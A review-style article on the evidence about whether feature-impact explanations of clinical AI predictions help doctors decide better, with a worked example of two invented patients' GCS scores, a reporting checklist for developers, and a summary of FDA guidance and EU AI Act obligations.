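Stable, readable signs help patients only if the doctors who see them make better decisions. Researchers have studied whether explanations improve decisions through experiments and interviews, nearly always with models that use images or tables. For text classifiers, the evidence is mostly ratings, such as those 28 experts gave to displays of psychosis interviews. Ratings measure which display doctors like, but not how they would use it.

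### Accepting advice and being right

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They decided on treatment for each invented patient, saw a computer's recommendation and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and a clinical interpretation. The abstract doesn't specify the model's input, but it was probably tabular data.

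The researchers measured acceptance as the weight of advice, which is how far a doctor moves towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (recommendation − first decision)

A doctor who ignores the recommendation scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

| | Recommendation alone | With SHAP chart | With chart and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
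| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability, all 63 (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Trust and satisfaction rose in the same order in all three groups of doctors. Trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated with acceptance. The pattern was weaker in some groups. Doctors in surgical departments had weights of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, and these differences could be due to chance. The clinical interpretation always came with the chart, so the study can't show whether doctors needed the chart.

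Higher acceptance improves decisions only when the recommendation is better than the doctor's own plan. Suppose a doctor plans to order 2 units of blood and the computer recommends 6. With the faculty's average weights, the doctor ends up at 3.4 units after seeing the recommendation alone and 4.9 after also seeing the chart and interpretation. The explanation therefore cuts the error from 2.6 units to 1.1 if the patient needs 6 units, but raises it from 1.4 to 2.9 if the patient needs 2.

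Explanations don't always increase acceptance either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. The AI's advice was probably based on tabular data. Its suggestions strongly influenced the doctors' doses, but adding a simple list of important features did not increase that influence. Doctors who said the explanations were more useful were also no more likely to have changed their prescriptions because of them.

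In a survey reported in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP values increased their trust in a model that classifies heartbeats. The survey didn't ask them to make a diagnosis with and without the reports, so it doesn't show whether the reports affected their diagnoses.

### Gains in accuracy

Explanations can improve decisions, but the gains beyond those from the prediction alone have been small. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists with a model that classifies skin images. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of cancers and harmless lesions they classified correctly, was 79.9% with the model's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. The difference was statistically significant, although only 34 dermatologists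 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a map of the influential areas. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

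*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested signed feature scores on tabular hospital data. Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared their doses with three specialists'.

| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
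| Confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The change attributable to the explanation itself, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not statistically significant. The clinicians also saw the same cases under all three conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Only the four junior clinicians became significantly more accurate. The four senior clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

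### Following wrong advice

An experiment can't detect over-reliance if the advice is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used a mock-up algorithm and showed participants only correct advice, so anyone who simply copied it would have appeared to be better at diagnosis.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a harder test that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without explanations. According to The Hospitalist, 226 got explanations and 231 did not, and each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The models read chest X-rays, and the explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of the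 image that most influenced the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also built models with deliberate biases, including one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps for these predictions highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs, but seeing them didn't help the clinicians recover.

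A clinician who saw coloured bones had to work out that the model was judging age. A chart of signed contributions that listed "age 84" as the largest might make the same fault easier to spot, but the experiment didn't test such a chart.

The largest recent experiment compared several kinds of explanation and deliberately included wrong predictions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with models that classify photographs of skin. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. Each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

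Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI, but the effect depended on whether the AI was right. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

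GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the most persuasive explanations. Its text had the best overall result only because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Below about 61%, lay people would do better with no AI. When the AI was right, the text's advantage over heatmaps and similar images was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

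The physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and without AI their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction and confidence raised this by 25.8 points, while seeing a written explanation as well raised it by 17.7 points over no AI. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. This is true on average, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant.

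Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because accuracy started at 11.5% and had little room to fall, and a physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores the same as before. Better evidence that experience helps is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

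The physicians were also affected. Among those who got written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's prediction before making their own diagnosis. The explanations had one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI.

Other evidence suggests that clinical training gives limited protection against over-reliance. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested clinical experts with medical images and found that written explanations led to severe over-reliance, though they could help when the experts also saw a map of the influential parts of the image. Explanations were most useful when right advice came with a correct explanation and wrong advice with an incorrect one. Clinicians lose this clue to whether the advice is right when a language model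 writes equally fluent reasons for both.

### Understanding the charts

A doctor can't use a feature-impact chart to check a prediction without knowing what the features mean. In interviews between 2022 and 2024, researchers showed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany a SHAP display for an imaginary patient. The display came from a project to detect early cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and fat, in people with lung cancer. The project's model reads PET/CT scans, and the display listed measurements of organs, muscles and fat.

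Seven of the clinicians said they were familiar with the features, but several of them knew only the names. Ten, including the oncologists and palliative care doctors who would have to explain the result to a patient, said they couldn't use the display to judge whether the prediction was valid. The two who said they could were both specialists in nuclear medicine, who read such scans but don't usually treat the patients.

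"GCS 8" doesn't have this problem, since any intensive-care doctor knows what it means. But the doctor may still not understand its score. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied explanations of QCancer, a regression tool that estimates cancer risk from tabular data. They showed lay people and medical students SHAP charts, leave-one-out charts or leave-one-out scores written as sentences.

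Participants felt they understood the leave-one-out explanations better than the SHAP charts and trusted them more. However, leave-one-out had this advantage only when its explanations were written as sentences, not when they were shown as charts. Participants seem to have preferred sentences to charts rather than one scoring method to the other.

The study's example shows that a clearly worded explanation can mislead. QCancer estimated a 65-year-old woman's risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet at 31.9%. In the text explanation, difficulty swallowing had increased the risk by 30.8%, her age by 28.7%, indigestion by 22.1%, heavy smoking by 17.7% and loss of appetite by 11.3%, while her body mass index had lowered it by 2.2%. These changes add up to 108 percentage points, more than three times the risk they explain. Each is correct as a leave-one-out score, but it would be a serious mistake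 to read them as shares of the total risk.

Rago and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which general practitioners saw a chart of each feature's weight in QCancer's predictions. The chart didn't increase their trust in QCancer or their use of it, perhaps because they found the chart hard to understand.

Doctors may prefer the simplest display even when another would tell them more. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* interviewed cardiovascular professionals about explanations of a model that uses clinical measurements. The professionals liked SHAP bars best because they could read them quickly. They saw the value of "what if" explanations, which show how a prediction would change with different measurements, but many found them too complex and slow for everyday use. Sweeping Patient B's GCS from 3 to 15 would give an explanation of this kind.

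### Two explanations of one alert

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia. The researchers asked what they would do if two explanations of the same prediction conflicted. The study used a tool that reads tabular hospital data, including vital signs, and warns up to eight hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate.

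Participants saw alerts for two patients, each with the top three factors from each of two scoring methods. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, while none of the other method's three factors matched it. For the second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

Most participants did not mind the conflict as long as the alert was accurate. Six said they trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and examine the patient to find the cause. Three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and a senior doctor said information out of context could be "sufficient to make me less certain".

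This tolerance is sensible if the alert is only meant to bring someone to the bedside. It is riskier if a doctor uses the explanation to decide what to treat, because two lists with different factors may suggest different problems. Both alerts in the interviews were also correct, but a doctor on the ward doesn't know in advance whether an alert is correct, and a strange explanation may be the only sign that it is false.

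Twelve of the 14 participants said that an explanation builds trust when it agrees with their own reasoning. Judging explanations this way favours plausible ones even when they are unfaithful to the model, although it is a natural way to judge a colleague.

### The same value with opposite signs

No known study has measured what clinicians decide when explanations show the same value raising risk in one patient and lowering it in another. This is true for classifiers that read text, tables or images.

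The insulin study comes closest, because it assessed features separately from the direction of their effects. Three endocrinologists reviewed the first version of the explanations. They agreed that 89.8% of the listed features affected the dose, but accepted the direction as well for only 63.3%. For about a quarter of the listed features, they agreed that the feature mattered but disagreed with the direction shown.

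He and colleagues responded by adding medical rules to how they calculated the scores. One patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The first version gave this combination a negative score, meaning it lowered the recommended dose. The specialists considered that wrong, and the new rules made the score positive. Across all items, agreement on feature and direction rose to 79.8%.

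These rules changed only the explanation, whereas a monotonic constraint would have changed the dosing model itself. If the insulin model really did lower its dose in response to that combination, the corrected chart would hide this. Better agreement therefore shows that the explanations became more plausible, but it can't show that they became more faithful to the model.

The same study also tested explanations whose scores made no medical sense. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the scores among the features, and specialists checked that no item was plausible by accident. The clinicians didn't know the explanations were faulty. The benefit of AI assistance shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors, although the recommended doses still came from the same model.

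The odd scores evidently affected the clinicians. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may reflect lower confidence, which is reasonable when a chart makes no sense. The study was also too small, with eight clinicians and ten cases, to reliably estimate the size of the effect.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) is a study of how people understand SHAP and LIME explanations. One participant couldn't see why LIME showed the same range of values for a feature in two different classes. The participant understood after the researchers explained that the result depended on interactions with other features, but had not found it intuitive. A doctor who sees "GCS 8" with opposite signs in two patients may need the same explanation, which an ordinary chart doesn't provide.

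These studies point to two likely mistakes with Patient B's −0.4. A doctor might dismiss a correct score because it contradicts medical training, as the Australian interviews suggest. Or a doctor might accept a score caused by a fault in the classifier after thinking of a good reason for it, such as that an overdose wears off. The experiment with biased X-ray models makes the second mistake plausible, since clinicians followed bad predictions even when shown evidence of the fault. Junior doctors are probably more prone to this second mistake.

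An experiment could measure both mistakes by showing clinicians pairs of patients like A and B. The reversal would match real outcomes in half the pairs and come from a classifier error in the other half. One group would see only the predictions, a second would also see ordinary charts, and a third would see charts that name the entry responsible for the reversal. The main measure would be the share of correct decisions, with trust as a secondary measure.

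Such an experiment would need many more participants than most studies of this kind have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 73% to 78%, each group would need to make roughly 1,200 assessments. If each clinician assesses nine patients, that means about 130 clinicians per group, and more if each clinician's answers tend to be right or wrong together.

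## Reading and reporting one patient's explanation

Until someone runs such an experiment, doctors can partly guard against both mistakes by reading the odd bar in a chart last. It catches the eye first, but its meaning depends on the prediction, the outcome, the reference and the words in the note. The table adds some invented details to the charts of Patients A and B.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
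|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 50% | 3.6% |
| Deaths among similar earlier patients | 41 of 80 (51%) | 4 of 120 (3.3%) |
| Outcome explained | Death in hospital | Death in hospital |
| Reference | 5,000 intensive-care patients, average GCS 11 | The same 5,000 patients |
| Starting value | −2.2 (10%) | −2.2 (10%) |
| Named bars | GCS 8 +1.1, bleed +0.8, age 74 +0.5 | Age 29 −0.7, GCS 8 −0.4, overdose +0.3 |
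| Rest of the record | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Source of the GCS bar | "GCS 8 (E2 V2 M4)" | "GCS 8 (E2 V2 M4) on arrival, 11 two hours later" |

### From the prediction to the note

If the prediction is wrong, the bars divide up a wrong number, so a doctor should first find out how often similar patients died. For Patient A, similar patients are those over 65 with a bleed inside the skull and a predicted risk of 40% to 60%. Of 80 such patients, 41 died, which is compatible with a true rate between 40% and 62%. For Patient B, similar patients are overdose patients with a predicted risk below 5%. Of 120 such patients, 4 died, which is compatible with a true rate between 1% and 8%. The doctor can call Patient B's risk low but shouldn't put much weight on the figure of 3.6%.

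The bars can't show poor calibration. Suppose the classifier underestimates everyone's log-odds by 1. Patient B's true risk is then 9%, and the starting value should be 23% instead of 10%, but every bar stays the same. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) recommends a calibration plot with a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0. A plot for the whole hospital can still look good when the predictions are wrong for a small group, such as young people who have taken an overdose.

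Both charts explain death in hospital, so a negative bar means the same thing in each. They also use the same reference group, whose average GCS is 11. A score of 8 is worse than that average, so both patients would have a positive bar if the classifier gave every GCS point the same weight. The choice of outcome and reference group therefore doesn't explain why Patient B's bar is negative.

The large bars show which features contributed most to the prediction. Patient A's three named bars add up to +2.4, slightly more than the whole rise from the starting value. In Patient B's chart, age matters more than the GCS. The bar for the rest of the record is also worth checking, because a total of −0.3 could combine contributions of +1.5 and −1.8. A good display lets the doctor expand that bar to see the individual contributions.

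It also helps to check whether the odd bar affects the decision. If Patient B's GCS had contributed +0.4 instead of −0.4, the log-odds would be −2.5 and the risk 7.6%. That would change the decision in a hospital that moves patients to closer monitoring at a predicted risk of 5%, but not in one that does so at 20%. This is only a rough guide, since in a classifier with interactions one bar can't change while the others stay the same.

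The doctor should then read the sentence in the note that the bar refers to. In Patient B's note, the words after "GCS 8" describe a patient who is waking up. The classifier may have learned that a low first score followed by a higher one is a good sign, though the chart alone can't confirm this. The sentence may also show that the score comes from an earlier admission, that someone copied it from the ambulance sheet, or that a breathing tube prevented the verbal test.

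A bar with the expected sign needs the same check. Suppose staff sedated Patient A for the scan and recorded the GCS of 8 afterwards. The +1.1 would look sensible, even though the score partly reflected the sedative. Röber and colleagues warn that simple explanations can feed confirmation bias when they match what the user already expects.

### What a negative score means

Suppose another patient's bar chart has a bar labelled "GCS 8, −0.3". A correct reading is: "With this record and this reference, the GCS of 8 lowered the classifier's estimate of the risk of death." On the log-odds scale, −0.3 multiplies the odds by 0.74.

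| Wrong reading | Error |
|---|---|
| "A low GCS protects this patient." | The score describes the classifier's estimate, not the effect of reduced consciousness on the patient. |
| "Raising the GCS would raise the risk." | The score compares 8 with the reference, not with a higher GCS in the same patient. |
| "The classifier must be broken." | A classifier that works correctly can produce this sign through an interaction or the choice of reference. |

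The first error is easier to recognise in a less familiar example. Zhang and colleagues discuss a model that predicts *E. coli* infection from the tabular records of 52,554 intensive-care patients. Sedative use was among its five most influential features according to SHAP. Sedated patients probably also have more catheters and breathing tubes, which give bacteria a way in, so a reader who took sedatives to be a cause might withhold them without preventing infections. Zhang and colleagues stress that SHAP values may reflect associations, confounding or faults in the data, and that questions about causes need separate methods.

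The second reading can be the opposite of the truth. In the invented classifier that uses only the GCS, each extra point lowers the log-odds by 0.3. If the reference group has an average GCS of 7, a GCS of 8 scores −0.3, but raising the GCS to 9 would lower the predicted risk from 31% to 25%.

Sarpong and Commey found a version of this reading in some published applied papers, which state that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score. No standard scoring method supports that claim without strong extra assumptions. A leave-one-out score comes closest, but even that score describes the effect of editing the record, not of a change in the patient.

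The third reading may be right, but the sign alone isn't enough evidence for it. A faulty classifier can also produce a chart in which every sign looks reasonable.

### Check the record, set the prediction aside or report it

When a feature's impact has a surprising sign, the doctor should first compare the record with the patient, looking for an old score, a denied finding, a missing component or a note that belongs to someone else. If the entry is wrong, someone should correct it and run the classifier again. Changing the bar by hand doesn't work. Turning Patient B's −0.4 into +0.4 gives a risk of 7.6%, which the classifier never predicted and nobody has compared with patients' outcomes.

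The doctor should set the prediction aside if the record is wrong and there is no time to rerun the classifier, if the patient is unlike those the classifier was trained and tested on, or if a large bar comes from irrelevant text, such as the placeholder for a removed name. A clear conflict with the examination is another good reason. If Patient B's pupils stopped reacting to light an hour after the note was written, a predicted risk of 3.6% shouldn't reassure anyone. Setting the prediction aside means making the decision as if the classifier had produced no result, without assuming the opposite of what it predicted.

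A case is worth reporting when the record is correct, the sign still makes no sense, and the bar is large enough to affect a decision. Smaller oddities are worth reporting if they recur in similar patients. A sign that could reflect treatment, as with asthma in the pneumonia model, is also worth reporting, even if the predictions are accurate. The people who maintain the classifier need the exact text it received, its version number, the time of the prediction, the chart, and a sentence about what the doctor expected. Notes change during the day, so they can't reproduce the score without the exact text.

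Given the details in the table, Patient B needs only the first of these steps. The record is correct, the patient is waking up, and the odd bar couldn't change the decision at a threshold of 20%. The doctor can continue the usual overdose care and mention the bar to the maintainers if it appears again.

### What the doctor can't settle at the bedside

The chart doesn't show which entry reversed the sign. Patients A and B differ in age, diagnosis and later GCS, any of which could be responsible. The reason may be that an overdose wears off, which is a reasonable guess, but only someone who can edit the notes and rerun the classifier can test it. The doctor also can't tell whether a retrained classifier would give the same sign, or whether a low GCS really goes with lower mortality in patients like B.

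Patient B's outcome will hardly help in checking the prediction. About one in 28 patients with a 3.6% risk dies, so neither death nor survival would prove the prediction right or wrong. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a true risk of 3.6% from one of 7.6%, you would need the outcomes of a little over 200 similar patients.

The doctor also cannot infer what would happen without treatment. The 3.6% reflects the care that earlier overdose patients received, so it does not justify leaving Patient B unobserved.

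### What developers should show beside the scores

Much of this reading is impossible if the chart consists only of coloured bars. A short label could supply what the doctor needs for Patient B's GCS:

```
GCS 8: -0.4 (from -0.5 to -0.3 in 20 repeated runs)
Unit: log-odds of death in hospital; negative = lower predicted risk
Compared with: 5,000 intensive-care patients, 2022-2024, average GCS 11
Method: SHAP; gaps filled from those patients' records
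Known interaction: after a sedative overdose, this classifier
  often gives a low GCS a negative score
Similar earlier patients: 4 of 120 died
```

The range in the first line shows how precisely the software estimated the score, not how certain the predicted risk is. A doctor could easily confuse the two, so the label gives the outcomes of similar patients separately. The line about the interaction should describe only what developers have tested. "Often gives a low GCS a negative score" describes the classifier's behaviour. Adding "because the drug wears off" would claim a cause that nobody has shown.

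Clinicians seem to want this kind of background. Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands about explanations for tabular data. About half brought up the model's background, such as its training data and validation, without being asked. Interviewees also wanted to know how certain a prediction was. They liked bar charts of feature scores for their simplicity, but one questioned whether it was really that simple.

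The full technical details can go on a linked page. Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting these details in July 2026. They wrote it for research papers and say it is not an agreed standard. The table applies the checklist to the invented classifier.

| Item | Entry for the invented classifier |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Fine-tuned encoder, version 2.3; log-odds of death in hospital |
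| 2. Features and display | Phrases and labelled fields; signed scores, not rescaled or clipped |
| 3. Reference | 5,000 intensive-care patients, 2022–2024 |
| 4. What replaces a missing feature | The same entry from a reference patient, whatever the rest of the record contains |
| 5. Sampling | 2,000 random orders of the features |
| 6. Mathematical guarantees | Exact scores add up to the prediction minus the starting value; they don't give the effect of changing one entry |
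| 7. Approximation and uncertainty | "GCS 8" ranges from −0.5 to −0.3 over 20 listed seeds |
| 8. Sanity check | Scores change almost completely when random weights replace the trained ones |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity 0.04 for random removals; scores move by at most 0.1 after harmless rewording |
| 10. Known faults | GCS and sedation are correlated, so some altered records are implausible |

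A careful reader can tell from the fourth item that these are interventional scores. Patients A and B also share a reference, an outcome and a scale, and the range for B's score is entirely below zero, so the classifier does treat a GCS of 8 differently in the two patients.

The eighth item detects methods whose scores hardly depend on the classifier. The developer replaces the trained weights with random ones, or trains a new classifier on shuffled outcomes, and checks that the scores change substantially. A method can pass this test without being faithful, so the ninth item requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

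Filling in the list need not take long. Sarpong and Commey's example for a credit-risk model fits in a paragraph, including a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. They also take the sensible view that a score that changes with the reference is a failure only if researchers don't state which reference they used, or if they present the score as the only correct one.

None of the ten items requires calibration or a written description of interactions, and a clinical chart needs both. Zhang and colleagues cover calibration and suggest a stricter stability rule, which is to repeat SHAP over 1,000 resampled datasets or several random seeds and fail a model if its influential features change direction or rank substantially. This rule applies to repeated analyses. If developers applied it to differences between patients, they would reject any classifier with a strong interaction,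 including one that had correctly learned how sedation affects the GCS.

Another of their safeguards is to reconsider a model if clinically implausible features dominate its explanations without justification. Such explanations are a good reason to investigate, but this safeguard is riskier because a developer could satisfy it by trying different scoring methods until the chart looked plausible. Reporting every method tried would make this easier to detect.

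### What US guidance and the EU AI Act require

Neither US guidance nor the EU AI Act requires impact scores or prescribes a way to calculate them. In the US, some software for clinicians falls outside medical device regulation, but only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. In its current non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends describing the inputs, the algorithm and its validation in plain language, and pointing out missing or unexpected values. Software for time-critical decisions can't meet the review condition, so a good chart wouldn't exempt software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. The FDA treats such software as a device. The EU's rules for high-risk AI start on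 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Under the Commission's text of *Article 13*, hospitals must then be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must include information relevant to explaining that output where applicable. *Article 14* adds that the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. *Article 26* requires hospitals to inform providers and authorities of risks or incidents. *Article 86* gives patients a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that significantly affect them, but only for Annex III systems. The Commission's examples of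 these in *Essential Services* include software that prioritises emergency patients without a clinical assessment. A classifier that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device would not give Patient A or B that right.
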